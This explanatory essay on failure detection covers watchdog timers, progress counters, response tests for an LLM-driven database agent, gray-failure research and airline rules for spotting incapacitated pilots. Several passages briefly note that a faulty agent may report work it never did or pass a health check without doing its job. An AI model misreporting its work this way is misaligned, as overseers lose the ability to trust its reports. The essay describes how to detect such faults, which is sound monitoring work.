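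Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, which suits work that happens irregularly. The designer sets the minimum and maximum acceptable times, and the manager also detects when the second checkpoint is never reached. Logical supervision checks the order of the steps. The designer lists which checkpoints may follow each checkpoint, and any other sequence counts as an error.

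| Design | A fault it catches in the oven | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog reset by a timer interrupt | The whole processor stops | The calculating task dies |
| Watchdog that needs a report from every task | The calculating task dies | The task reports on time but uses an old temperature |
| Windowed watchdog | A runaway loop resets the timer constantly | A task dies while an interrupt resets the timer on schedule |
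| Alive supervision | The calculating task runs half as often as it should | The task starts every cycle but skips the calculation, if its only checkpoint is at the start |
| Deadline supervision | A temperature reading begins but never finishes | The reading never begins, so the clock for it never starts |
| Logical supervision | The controller sends a power setting without calculating a new one | The controller stops between two correct steps and reports nothing more |

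Each of the three supervisions can catch some faults that the others miss, so a designer may use all of them on the same task. More checkpoints catch more faults, but AUTOSAR warns that they also make the configuration large and complex. None of the designs in the table would detect a temperature sensor stuck at 180 degrees if every task ran on time and in order. Some watchdogs also send the software questions and check the answers, which is a stronger test of whether it can still calculate.

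The watchdog manager is also software and can fail. In AUTOSAR's design, the manager regularly sets a counter to some number, say five, and the routine that resets the hardware watchdog lowers it by one at each reset. When the counter reaches zero, the routine stops resetting the watchdog. If the routine runs every 100 milliseconds and the watchdog waits another 500 before restarting the system, the restart comes within about a second of the manager failing. A timer interrupt can safely run this routine, because it can't keep resetting the watchdog for long after the manager stops.

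This protects against a manager that stops, but not against one that runs and gives wrong results. AUTOSAR acknowledges that a programming error or memory fault could make the manager keep renewing the permission, and suggests adding checkpoints to the manager itself. A manager that shares a processor with what it supervises also cannot detect a missed deadline in certain interrupt routines, because a deadlock there stops the manager too, leaving the hardware watchdog as the last resort.

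### Choosing a step that counts as progress

An oven controller repeats the same cycle for years, so its monitor mostly needs to check that the cycles are regular and orderly. The database agent has a job to finish, so its monitor needs a progress counter, a number that the agent raises whenever it completes a step. If the number doesn't rise within a set time, the monitor flags a possible stall, even if the heartbeats arrive on time. Gosmar and colleagues' draft protocol allows for this kind of check on AI agents.

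The counter's usefulness depends mostly on what counts as a step. "Sent a request to the language model" is a bad choice, because the agent can send one and then wait forever. "Received an answer" is better, but the answer may be useless. A good step has an effect outside the agent, such as a corrected address that the database has accepted, and the counter should rise only after that effect. It is even better if the monitor can read the count from the database, because a faulty agent may report work it never did.

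The size of a step determines how quickly the monitor can detect a stall. If a two-hour job has four steps of about half an hour each, the monitor must wait longer than half an hour before it can report a stall. If the same job has 240 steps of about 30 seconds, a limit of a few minutes between steps may be enough. Very small steps, such as single words arriving from a language model, allow a still shorter limit but show little more than that the program is busy.

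An agent stuck in a loop can keep raising a badly chosen counter indefinitely. Suppose the model suggests a postcode, the database rejects it, and the agent asks the model again and gets the same postcode. Each request finishes normally, so a counter of finished requests keeps rising even though the address is still wrong.

A monitor can catch a stalled system by tracking how much work remains. A whole number that falls with every step and cannot go below zero can fall only a limited number of times, and programmers use the same reasoning to prove that a loop will end. For example, if an agent has 4,000 addresses to correct, the number remaining can fall at most 4,000 times, provided that nothing puts an address back on the list. If the agent keeps asking about the same postcode, the monitor detects that the number has stopped falling.

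This works well for a fixed list but badly for open-ended work. When an agent is looking for the cause of a software fault, the number of places to search isn't known in advance, and each discovery may add more. The number remaining can therefore rise while the agent is making progress, and a monitor that treats every rise as a failure would stop it. A limit on total time or cost is cruder, but it still works when the amount of remaining work is unknown. Loop detectors are another option for agents driven by language models.

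### A progress counter for the database agent

The database agent rewrites 4,000 rows in one transaction. Other sessions can't see the changes until the agent commits, so the monitor would have to rely on the agent's own count until then. The agent could instead commit the corrections in 40 batches of 100 rows and write the new total to a small progress table in the same transaction as each batch. The total then can't rise unless the corrections have taken effect, and the monitor can read it without querying the agent.

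The drawback is that a failure halfway leaves some addresses corrected and others not. That is acceptable here because each address makes sense without the rest, but it would not be acceptable for a transfer between two bank accounts.

Suppose a batch normally takes 30 seconds, including the calls to the language model, and very rarely takes more than two minutes. The monitor could allow three minutes between batches. If the model's answer doesn't arrive after batch 23, the total stays at 2,300 corrections while 18 more heartbeats come in on time, and then the monitor raises an alarm. Those corrections are safe. If the agent gets the model's answers before it opens the transaction for a batch, the hang leaves no rows locked.

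The three-minute limit on each batch also limits how long the whole job can run without setting off an alarm. An agent that took just under three minutes per batch would need about two hours for 40 batches, instead of the usual 20 minutes. If the monitor counted single rows and kept the same limit, the agent could take more than eight days without setting off an alarm. Counting smaller steps therefore helps only if the time limit is shortened to match.

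The company could also keep its existing heartbeat monitor and use AUTOSAR's expiring permission. After each batch, the main loop would allow the background routine to send 18 more heartbeats. If no batch followed, the heartbeats would stop after three minutes, and the ordinary 25-second timeout would then raise the alarm. This would catch the hang, but an engineer reading the alarm would see only that the heartbeats had stopped and might think the agent had crashed.

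As with any timeout, neither arrangement can distinguish a hung call from a slow one, and the monitor still has to detect when the agent is waiting for a person's approval.

What the monitor counts also matters if the agent starts repeating itself. After a bug, it might return to the first row and correct the same addresses again. A tally of corrections would keep rising, eventually past 4,000, while a record of which rows are done would not change. But even that record can't show whether the corrections are right. The agent could write the same wrong postcode into all 4,000 rows, one batch every 30 seconds, and the record would still show every row done on schedule.

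## What does an independent response test add?

A progress counter can reveal a hang only while the agent has work available. When the database agent has finished its list or is waiting for a person to approve a change, the count stops just as it would after a hang. In a response test, the monitor gives the agent a small question or task that it can answer correctly only if the part that controls its actions is working, then checks the answer. Airline crews do something similar with a silent colleague under the two-communication rule.

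A response test should meet four requirements:

- The question is fresh, so the agent can't have prepared the answer in advance.
- The answer depends on the question, so replaying an old answer doesn't work. If the right reply is always "OK", asking a new question each time gains nothing.
- The agent has to answer through the same path that it uses to act. For the database agent, this path runs from its list of jobs through the language model to a committed change in the database.
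- Something outside the agent checks both the answer and the time it took.

### Tests that a hung agent can pass

A common check requests a program's health page, a web page that returns a success code while the program is working. If a separate thread serves the page, the database agent can hang on its call to the language model and still pass. A cache between the monitor and the agent may also return a stored copy of the page after the whole process has crashed. Container platforms use similar probes to check whether a process is alive and ready for requests. Gosmar and colleagues point out that an agent can pass such a probe while its model provider is limiting its requests, because the process itself is healthy.

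A test is also weaker if it shares a clock, a network or a power supply with the agent. Suppose the program that times the answers runs on the same virtual machine as the agent, and the physical computer pauses that virtual machine for five minutes. If the virtual machine's clock stops too, an answer that took five minutes appears to have taken a second.

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables both a system and its safeguard. If a monitor is down 1% of the time for reasons unrelated to the agent, it misses about one agent failure in 100. But if one agent failure in ten comes from a power cut that also stops the monitor, it misses about 11 in 100. Adding a second monitor on the same power supply would only reduce this to about 10, while moving the first monitor to a different supply would reduce it to about one.

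A monitor in another building can lose its connection to a healthy agent and raise a false alarm. This is usually better than missing a failure, because somebody will investigate the alarm. A monitor that loses power raises no alarm, so it needs to send its own heartbeats to a system elsewhere.

### Question-and-answer watchdogs

An ordinary watchdog accepts the same reset signal every time, while a question-and-answer watchdog requires the answer to a calculation. Texas Instruments' *Q&A Watchdog Timer Configuration for DRV3205-Q1* (2016) describes one in a chip that drives an electric motor on commands from a separate processor.

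The processor requests a number, called the question, from the chip and uses a fixed series of arithmetic steps to compute four answers. It must send three of them in one time window and the last in the next. The chip checks the values, their order and their timing. After a correct round, the chip lowers a failure count and produces a new number. After a bad round, it raises the count and keeps the old number. When the count reaches a limit set by the designer, the chip can switch off the transistors that power the motor, which also ends the processor's last command.

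The longest detection time is the limit multiplied by the combined length of the two windows. With windows of 11 and 5.5 milliseconds and a limit of four, the chip detects a dead processor within 66 milliseconds.

This meets the requirement for an outside check well, because the chip has its own clock and evaluates the responses itself. The questions are weaker, because the number has only 16 possible values and Texas Instruments supplies a table of all the answers for designers who don't need the processor to do the arithmetic. If the processor uses the table, passing the test no longer shows that it can calculate. In a later chip that Texas Instruments (2022) documents, the processor may generate each question itself, so the questions change but are predictable.

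A bigger weakness is that a controller can pass the test without doing its work. Texas Instruments notes that designers typically send the answers either from a timer interrupt or from a loop of critical code. If the oven controller from the watchdog example used the interrupt, it would keep sending the right answers after its calculating task had stopped. The designer could instead have each of the three oven tasks calculate one of the first three answers and the supervising routine calculate the last, so that an answer would be missing if a task stopped.

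AMD's *Windowed Q&A Mode* (2026) describes much the same exchange in a current processor chip, where the watchdog timer compares each response with expected values calculated at startup. If the same faulty code produced the expected values and the later responses, both could be wrong in the same way and the test would pass. According to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, the watchdog may be inside the microcontroller or in a separate power-management chip. A separate chip is less likely to fail along with the processor, though both may still depend on the same battery.

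### When the monitor and the users disagree

Many failures escape a test because the test takes a different route from the real work. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) uses incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud service to define gray failure precisely. A system has a gray failure when at least one of its users, which may be a person or a program, observes that it is unhealthy while its own monitor observes that it is healthy. Because the definition depends on this disagreement, a fault stops being a gray failure once the monitor detects it.

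In one kind of incident at Azure, a faulty driver cut a customer's virtual machine off from the network. The machine's heartbeats still reached the monitor because they didn't use the broken connection. The machine sent them to a program on the same physical computer, which forwarded them. Azure didn't act until the customer complained.

A single test message can miss a fault that many users notice. Suppose a network has four central switches and one drops packets at random. If each message takes a random switch, a test message has a 25% chance of crossing the faulty one. But a web server may split a customer's request into 20 messages to other servers and wait for all the replies. The chance that at least one of those messages crosses the faulty switch is 1 − (3/4)²⁰, or 99.7%.

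Missing a gray failure can also lead to the wrong repair. An Azure storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that assigned data to it. The server crashed under new data, restarted, received more data and crashed again. When Azure removed it, the remaining servers took on more data and began to fail in the same way.

Huang and colleagues write that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on their experience and give no counts. *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024), a later conference talk, makes the same argument with further cases from Azure. The cases show how such failures escape detection, but not how common they are.

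### Panorama: asking the callers

If users notice a fault before the monitor does, the monitor can collect their reports. *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents Panorama, a system that does this. An analysis tool finds the places in a program's source code where one process or thread calls another, and inserts short reporting instructions there. When a call fails, the caller handles the error as before but also reports it. Successful calls count as evidence of health. Panorama groups the reports by caller and type of operation, gives more weight to recent ones, and takes a majority across callers, so that a single caller with a problem of its own can't determine the result.

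Panorama's first version missed a failure in ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate their work. A corrupted message had killed the thread that processed requests. Another thread kept adding requests to the dead thread's queue, which by default had room for more than two billion, and Panorama counted each addition as a success. The designers then added a "pending" status for calls that only hand work over. If no evidence of completion follows, pending reports eventually count against the component. Panorama also makes a pending report before any call that might block for a long time, so a call that never returns still leaves evidence. The database agent's call to the language model might also block for a long time.

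Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 gray failures that had disrupted real services built on ZooKeeper and three data-storage systems. Panorama detected each one in 0.2 to 7 seconds. They also tried each system's built-in detector, the phi accrual detector and an earlier research system, Falcon. Within 300 seconds, these detectors caught only one failure, which the Cassandra database's built-in detector reported after 86 seconds. The comparison favours Panorama because in all 15 cases the affected system had looked healthy during the original outage. The difference was smaller for plain crashes, but Panorama was still faster than the built-in detectors in six of eight cases.

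False alarms were rare in a 25-hour run with ZooKeeper. Panorama issued 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were "unhealthy", all in the first 22 seconds while the system started up. The reporting slowed the tested systems by less than 3%. Panorama's majority vote protects against one faulty caller, but when the researchers overloaded many of the callers at once, it wrongly judged a healthy server to be faulty.

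Panorama also needs callers. Few programs call the database agent, which mostly calls others, and an idle agent produces no evidence either way.

### Falcon: observers in several layers

*Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network* (Leners, Wu and colleagues, 2011) describes Falcon, a system designed to detect crashes faster. Falcon places observers, called spies, in four layers: the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. A spy usually has one part inside its layer that gathers evidence and another part one layer down that can stop the layer above. In the operating system, for example, a high-priority process raises a counter every millisecond, and the virtual-machine software underneath checks every 100 milliseconds that the counter has risen.

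This arrangement handles one form of common-cause failure. If the operating system crashes, the part of the spy inside it stops too, but the part below detects the missing increments. This protection ends at the bottom of the stack. If the network switch doesn't respond, Falcon can't distinguish a crash from a delay, so it waits without reporting a result.

The application spy runs a check the program's developer writes. For ZooKeeper, it checks whether the service has recently processed a client request, and a separate component sends harmless requests at a low rate so there is always something to process. This comes close to a response test because the requests go through the program's normal processing.

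When a spy suspects a crash but isn't sure, it kills the layer before reporting it as down. Like Isis, Falcon makes its suspicions true, but it tries to kill as little as possible, for instance one process rather than the whole machine. If the spies miss a failure, Falcon falls back on a long timeout, which the researchers set at five minutes.

Falcon's median detection time for seven kinds of failure was between 75.5 and 369 milliseconds, measured with its killing function switched off. The detectors used for comparison had timeouts of about five or ten seconds and sent a message only every five seconds. Falcon checked ten times a second, which was practical because most of its checks stay on one machine.

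Leners and colleagues also created seven temporary conditions, such as heavy load, in which nothing had failed. Falcon correctly did nothing in five of them. It killed a healthy operating system when virtual machines competed for memory, and it cut off a healthy machine in 4 of 15 runs when a flood of messages filled the network. So Falcon's reports that something is down are always true, but they don't prove that anything was wrong before Falcon acted.

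Falcon caught none of the 15 gray failures in Panorama's tests. This is not very surprising, because its spies mainly check for layers that have stopped, and a server that refuses every write can still be busy. Placing observers deeper in the system provides evidence faster, but which failures they detect still depends on what they check.

### Active tests and independent measurements

An active test sends its own requests to the system. Kaleidoscope, a monitoring tool described in *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019), regularly creates, reads, writes and deletes files in the storage system it watches. Testing all four operations is wise because one can fail while others still work. In one of Panorama's 15 cases, a faulty disk mainly affected writes, so a test that only read data could have passed throughout.

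Passive monitoring relies on work that happens anyway. *Deepview* describes another system used at Azure, which combined reports of virtual-disk failures from across the cloud to locate the faulty component. The system cut the time to detect incidents to under ten minutes. That is far slower than a local check, but the evidence came from real failures on customers' machines.

A monitor can also compare an agent's output with an independent measurement. A second thermometer in an oven would reveal that the controller's own sensor was stuck at 180 degrees. Asking the controller arithmetic questions could not reveal this. Barr proposed a similar check for Toyota's second chip, which would compare the brake with the throttle.

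The comparison can miss a frozen controller when nothing is changing. If the controller freezes after the oven has settled at the right temperature, its last power setting remains correct and both thermometers agree. The fault shows only when somebody opens the door. An active test could raise the target by two degrees and check that the heater responds, but this would disturb whatever is in the oven. It is sensible to compare measurements continuously and save the active test for long steady periods, ideally between loads.

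### Reasons not to test all the time

Tests take up capacity, which does the most harm when the system is already struggling. In their paper on gray failure, Huang and colleagues warn that too much probing can make a degraded system worse. Gosmar and colleagues add that the traffic grows with the number of observers as well as agents, so five dashboards that each query 100 agents send 500 queries a round. One monitor querying on behalf of all five would send 100. Falcon also saves traffic because its switch normally counts any message from a machine as a sign of life. The switch sends a probe only when the machine has been silent or five seconds have passed since the last probe.

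A test can also disrupt real work. A test write may hold a lock that a customer's change needs, and if an agent driven by a language model runs the test and its next task in the same conversation, the test may affect that task. The test should therefore be short, run in a fresh conversation and leave behind no data that other programs will use.

Gosmar and colleagues also object that a crashed agent can't answer, so the monitor must still rely on silence. This is true, and the limits on timeouts apply to a response test too. An agent in the middle of a slow but valid call may be unable to answer until the call ends. The test is mostly useful when the agent answers correctly, since a correct answer shows much more than a heartbeat does. A missing answer is less informative, and one missing answer is seldom enough to justify taking control.

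### A test for the database agent

The agent now commits its corrections in batches and records each batch in a progress table. A rising total in the table shows that the action path works, so the monitor does not need to test a busy agent. It could send a test once the total has not risen for three minutes, and then every ten minutes until it rises again. An agent idle all day would receive about 144 tests, each requiring one short call to the language model.

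For each test, the monitor picks a real address, removes the postcode and adds a random 12-digit code. It puts these in the agent's ordinary job list as a correction to a reserved customer-table row that mailings and reports leave out. The agent has to take the job, get the postcode from the language model, write the postcode and the code to the row with its usual credential, and commit the change. The monitor runs on another machine, reads the row through its own connection and times the result with its own clock.

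The random code rules out a replayed answer. The postcode brings the language model into the test, which matters because the original hang was in a call to the model. If a separate thread handled the test jobs, the agent could pass while its main loop was stuck, so the programmers must not let test jobs bypass that loop.

An idle agent should finish the test within seconds, so a limit of one minute is generous. An agent waiting for a person's approval can also pass if it can take other jobs meanwhile. The test then distinguishes a legitimate wait from a hang without relying on the agent's status report.

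The monitor itself should also write to a second reserved row. Otherwise, a database fault would look like an agent fault.

| Agent's test write | Monitor's own write | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and on time | Succeeds | The agent's action path worked just now |
| Missing | Succeeds | The agent is hung or slow, or has lost something that only it needs, such as its token or the language model |
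| Missing | Fails | The database or a shared network is at fault, and the test gives no verdict on the agent |
| Right code, wrong postcode | Succeeds | The agent can act, but its model or its instructions may be faulty |
| Correct but late | Succeeds | The agent works, but too slowly for this limit |

A correct answer would not prove that the agent can do its real work. Another program might have locked the customers' rows but not the reserved one, or the agent might handle a simple address but get stuck on a strange one. A correct answer also would not show that the earlier corrections were right, and the agent could still hang a second after passing.

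Even an obedient agent might pass the test and still be impossible to stop, if jobs and tests reach it through a table but stop orders arrive over a chat connection that has failed. Sending some of the tests over the chat connection would check that connection too.

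## How do airlines recognise a pilot who has stopped functioning?

Airlines rely mainly on the other pilot to notice. One pilot flies the aircraft while the other monitors by checking the instruments, making standard callouts and listening for the replies. Both have controls, so the monitoring pilot can take over if the flying pilot stops responding properly.

*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the 2012 *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* from ICAO, the United Nations civil aviation agency, defines incapacitation as any physical or mental state that "adversely affects performance". The definition is broad because the cause matters little during the flight. A brief seizure, exhaustion and worry about a serious personal problem may have similar effects, and the other pilot often can't tell them apart. The monitoring pilot should therefore look for lost function and leave the diagnosis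 to a doctor.

### Obvious, subtle and cognitive incapacitation

When a pilot's incapacitation is obvious, the rest of the crew notices immediately. SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation*, an entry in an online reference on aviation safety, gives an example from July 2022. The first officer was flying an Airbus A320 out of Surabaya, Indonesia, and noticed one minute after takeoff that the captain, who had died, was sitting rigid.

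A subtle incapacitation has few outward signs. It is often partial, so the pilot looks well and keeps working, but performs worse than usual and may not know that anything is wrong. A pilot can lose consciousness during an approach to landing and stay upright. If the autopilot is flying, the monitoring pilot doesn't expect the colleague to move the controls, and may notice nothing until the colleague misses an expected action.

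A pilot with cognitive incapacitation can move and talk but is disoriented, mentally impaired or obstinate. An obstinate pilot can still answer questions, as can an agent that functions but disobeys. ICAO's chapter quotes a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System about a captain who twice descended below the assigned altitude, by 400 and 500 feet, while the other pilot called out the error. The captain corrected slowly and missed several radio calls, but the rest of the trip was reasonably normal. Such incidents tend to recur, so a colleague who flies with the same captain for a month may recognise a problem that no single flight would reveal.

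Mild incapacitation is common. More than 3,000 airline pilots answered anonymous surveys in 1968 and 1988, and about 30% said they had been incapacitated during a flight. Most had stomach or bowel trouble, and only about 4% thought their incapacitation had directly threatened the flight. Gastroenteritis usually leaves a pilot enough time to hand over control. The surveys probably undercount subtle cases because a pilot who never noticed the problem couldn't report it.

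### From simulations to a procedure

In 81 simulated incapacitations, some obvious and some subtle, pilots needed both a way to detect the subtle ones before the situation became critical and an organised way to respond.

The crew should respond in three separate steps, in order. First, the remaining pilot keeps control of the aircraft, because starting with first aid might leave nobody flying it. Next, the crew attends to the incapacitated pilot, who can be a hazard as well as a distraction on the flight deck. The cabin crew should take charge of the patient and preferably move them out. Finally, the remaining pilot reorganises the cockpit and lands.

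The two-communication rule meets the need for detection. It tells crew members to strongly suspect a subtle incapacitation in either of these situations:

- A colleague does not respond appropriately to two spoken communications.
- A colleague does not respond appropriately to a single spoken communication about a significant deviation from a standard operating procedure or from the standard flight profile, which is the normal pattern of heights, speeds and turns.

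A pilot who ignores one remark may just be busy. But if the aircraft is already well below its proper path, one unanswered communication is enough to suspect that the pilot has stopped functioning, because the deviation is also evidence. African Pilot (2025) reports that new guidelines from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, still treat two unanswered prompts in a critical phase of flight as a warning sign.

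### Suspecting a pilot and taking control

The two-communication rule only tells a pilot when to suspect that a colleague has stopped functioning, so the authority to take over has to come from another instruction. *Order in the Cockpit* (Pope, 1988) attributes the rule to United Airlines and reports that most flight managers add that the monitoring pilot takes command and control if the safety of the flight is about to be compromised.

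Under the two-challenge rule, the monitoring pilot takes control if two challenges bring no effective correction. *The Human Factor*, a column in *Flying* magazine, gives the example of an aircraft that sinks below the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent. An instrument shows the error in dots. The monitoring pilot calls "Half-dot low and increasing", and the pilot flying should reply "Correcting" and correct the descent. If there is no reply, or the aircraft keeps sinking, the monitoring pilot calls "One dot low and increasing". If that brings no effective correction either, the monitoring pilot says "I have the controls" and abandons the approach.

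Under this rule, the monitoring pilot doesn't have to decide whether the colleague is ill. The monitoring pilot also takes control from a colleague who keeps saying "Correcting" but never corrects. The column describes a navy officer in the back seat of an F-14 whose pilot lost control during a training flight. The officer asked twice whether the pilot had control, got no positive answer and ejected them both. They hit the water four seconds after their parachutes opened. The officer later said that without the rule he would have asked once more. This is one anecdote from somebody who taught the rule, but it shows why it helps to fix the number of challenges in advance.

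The rule also needs defined limits. For an approach, the column suggests a callout when the aircraft is more than ten knots too fast or five too slow, or when it descends faster than 1,000 feet a minute. It warns against limits that are too strict, because pilots will ignore them.

Pope describes how a takeover can go wrong. Suppose a captain stops correcting the aircraft's path on an approach in poor visibility. The monitoring pilot asks about it twice, gets no reply and takes the controls. The captain then comes round with no memory of the questions, and last remembers the instruments showing a perfect approach. The takeover makes no sense to the captain, and both pilots may pull on the controls. Pope expects one of them would give way if both had practised this in training, but he isn't certain. The database agent is in a similar position to the captain's when its answer arrives forty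 minutes late.

In another of Pope's scenarios, a captain wanders 20 degrees off course and climbs 700 feet above the assigned altitude without explanation. A junior copilot asks, "Are you all right, sir?" The captain answers, "Of course!" The copilot stops suspecting incapacitation, and the aircraft goes into another turn. The question is a poor test because almost anyone who can still speak would give the same answer. Pope's better question mentions the course and altitude, so the captain has to explain the deviation or correct it.

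A healthy captain may also resent the takeover, and a struggle between two fit pilots could cause an accident. Pope therefore reports a softer version of the added sentence for unexplained deviations that don't come from illness, in which the monitoring pilot must "be prepared" to take command. This lets the monitoring pilot ask further questions, but it also requires the judgement that the two-challenge rule was meant to remove.

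### Do copilots take over in time?

According to the column in Flying, the two-challenge rule followed research and accidents that showed about 25% of copilots would let an incapacitated captain continue even a wildly unstable approach if the incapacitation wasn't obvious. The column doesn't name a study, and ICAO's chapter doesn't include the figure. Without the original research, we can't know how many copilots took part or what counted as letting the captain continue. If the figure is right, it describes copilots before they had the rule.

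Better evidence comes from a study published in 1984 by the medical director of a British airline. During routine competency checks in a simulator, pilots faced more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical phases of flight. In about 500 of them, the instructors added another major failure to create a worst case. Of the other 800 or so, only 1 in 400 ended in a simulated crash. In the rest, the second pilot took control successfully. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* calls this the most comprehensive study to date, but gives no crash rate for the cases with the added failure.

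One crash in 400 would mean about two crashes in the 800 uncomplicated cases. A 95% confidence interval for two in 800 runs from roughly 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 110, so the study gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The chapter also warns that crews could anticipate the simulated incapacitations. Pilots expect something to go wrong in a competency check in a way they don't on the fourth flight of an ordinary day.

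The British result is compatible with the 25% claim, because a copilot can let a bad approach continue for far too long and still take over before a crash. Training may also have improved between the two, because ICAO began to require incapacitation training for two-pilot crews in the 1970s.

### Where the factor of 1,000 comes from

ICAO's chapter bases the medical risk a pilot may carry on a target of no more than one fatal accident per 10 million flying hours. It allows human failure to cause a tenth of these accidents, and medical incapacitation to cause a tenth of the human failures. The limit for incapacitation is therefore one fatal accident per billion hours.

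The calculation then assumes that each flight lasts an hour and that incapacitation is equally likely at any moment. Only the first and last three minutes are critical, which is a tenth of the flight. Of the incapacitations in those six minutes, 1 in 100 is assumed to cause a fatal accident. This is deliberately more pessimistic than the simulator's 1 in 400, and it lies just outside the confidence interval above. The share of all in-flight incapacitations that end in a fatal accident is therefore:

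1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000

So regulators assume that the second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000, and they allow each pilot one incapacitation per million hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is about 0.9% a year, which regulators round to 1% and call the 1% rule. A pilot with a higher predicted risk may not fly in a two-pilot crew. The calculation includes only one pilot's risk. If both pilots are at the limit, the chance that one becomes incapacitated doubles, and so does the expected rate of fatal accidents.

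Most pilots are probably well below the limit. Flight Safety Foundation (2012) reports that two British researchers examined all known incapacitations among the 16,145 professional pilots licensed in the United Kingdom in 2004 and found 36 cases, or about 0.2%. This figure averages over pilots of all ages and can't include cases that nobody noticed.

The 1/10 in the calculation depends on the second pilot as well as on flight times. The calculation treats every incapacitation outside the critical minutes as harmless, which is reasonable only if somebody in the cockpit eventually notices and takes over. If one in 1,000 of these cases ended in a fatal accident, the overall figure would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 530.

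### Flying without the person who asks

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during parts of the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots. The second pilot would be on board as a backup but, while asleep, could not notice that the flying pilot had stopped responding.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, and list detecting incapacitation among the main challenges. The solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. Current European guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the seat while the other flies, but for no more than 45 minutes, and the pilot must then wait another 20 minutes before taking control.

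Leaving one pilot in sole charge, even briefly, carries some risk. In February 2024, the captain of an Airbus A321 left the flight deck during the cruise, and the first officer had a seizure almost immediately. The captain could not get back in at first. A month earlier, the captain of an A320 was taking a planned sleep when the first officer fell asleep too. The aircraft flew more than 200 nautical miles before the captain woke, and air traffic control had no contact with it for almost half an hour. SKYbrary, which describes both cases, also explains why controllers are a poor substitute for a second pilot. They may not notice a problem until nobody answers the radio, because an aircraft on autopilot will probably stay on its planned route. Even then, they can keep other aircraft away but cannot fly the plane.

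Waking the second pilot also takes time. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Rutten and colleagues report no such effect on crews' performance in a simulator experiment when a solo period ended early. But the crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because one pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that solo cruising is as safe as flying with two pilots. Its main concerns included how to monitor pilots for incapacitation, as well as fatigue, sleep inertia, cross-checks and physiological needs such as using the toilet. It wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors a pilot's alertness and detects incapacitation, and to prove its benefits on two-pilot flights first. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline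 to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the regulator doesn't expect a decision on new rules until the end of the decade.

IFALPA welcomed the result. In Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the federation says there is now scientific evidence for its safety concerns and objects to trading safety for "commercial convenience". Pilots and manufacturers both have a financial stake in the outcome, but the concern about incapacitation doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Still, the finding is narrower than IFALPA implies. The manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a solo pilot's handovers, so the researchers couldn't estimate how well these would work. The safety case for single-pilot flight remains unproven in current cockpits, but a future cockpit could change that.

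The US Federal Aviation Administration has also restricted flying alone, announcing in September 2026 that it would stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) attributes the decision to accident data and widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions, including falsified records. The decision does not concern airliners and is not evidence about pilot incapacitation.

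### Detecting incapacitation from the body or the stick

Monitoring the pilot's body could replace the colleague's questions, but the field is at an early stage. *Pilot Medical Monitoring* (Brokaw, Reston and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Federal Aviation Administration, reports that organisations have begun to explore such monitoring and sets out the initial capabilities it would need. Under EASA's plans, it also still has to be proven.

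A pulse sensor would have the same weakness as a program's heartbeat, because an unconscious pilot normally still has a pulse. Sensors that track the eyes or measure alertness would come closer to detecting whether the pilot can still function. But real cases are so rare that a sensor with one false alarm every 10,000 hours would produce 100 false alarms for each real case, even for a pilot at the 1% limit. That may be acceptable if the alarm only wakes a colleague, but it is much less acceptable if the alarm starts an automatic landing.

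Trujillo and Gregory, in *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation*, measured how the pilot handles the aircraft instead. Both worked at NASA. In their simulator experiments, a display told the pilot when to raise or lower the nose, and the pilot moved a stick to follow it. A program predicted the stick's position from the displayed command by means of adjustable weights. It then compared the prediction with the real stick and adjusted the weights to reduce the error:

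change in weights = gain × command term × (actual stick position − predicted position)

The gain determines how quickly the weights change. For each run, the researchers looked for the gain that made the predictions match the pilot's inputs most closely. If the best gain is higher than usual for that pilot, the program has to adapt faster to predict the inputs, which suggests that the pilot's way of flying is changing.

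The predictions were fairly accurate. In the first experiment, the mean error was 0.046 on a scale where the stick moves from −1 to 1, against 0.112 for a second method. In another experiment, 17 people flew a simulated aircraft whose control surfaces jammed or began to move slowly partway through the flight. On average, the best gain rose during the failure and fell afterwards. It also differed from person to person, so a practical system might need a baseline for each pilot.

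The pilots in these experiments were all healthy, and they adapted appropriately when the aircraft changed. The experiments therefore show that the method can detect a change in control behaviour, but not that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot. Puzzlingly, the gain changed even when an automatic controller compensated for the failure almost instantly, and the change wasn't largest when the controller never compensated. Trujillo and Gregory want corroboration from eye tracking, physiological measures or the aircraft's sensors before automation takes control from a partly impaired pilot.

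The method also works only when the pilot is actively steering. In the proposed solo periods, the autopilot would have to be on, so there would be no stick movements to predict. The method therefore couldn't distinguish an unconscious pilot from a healthy one, just as a frozen oven controller looks the same as a working one while the temperature is steady.

Trujillo and Gregory suggest that the same approach might detect software faults in an autopilot. If the autopilot's control behaviour changed while the aircraft showed no fault, the system might hand control to the pilot. A monitor could similarly compare the database agent's time per batch with a prediction based on the number of difficult addresses. But any update to the language model might change the agent's normal behaviour, and the monitor would then need a new baseline.

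### What a software monitor can borrow

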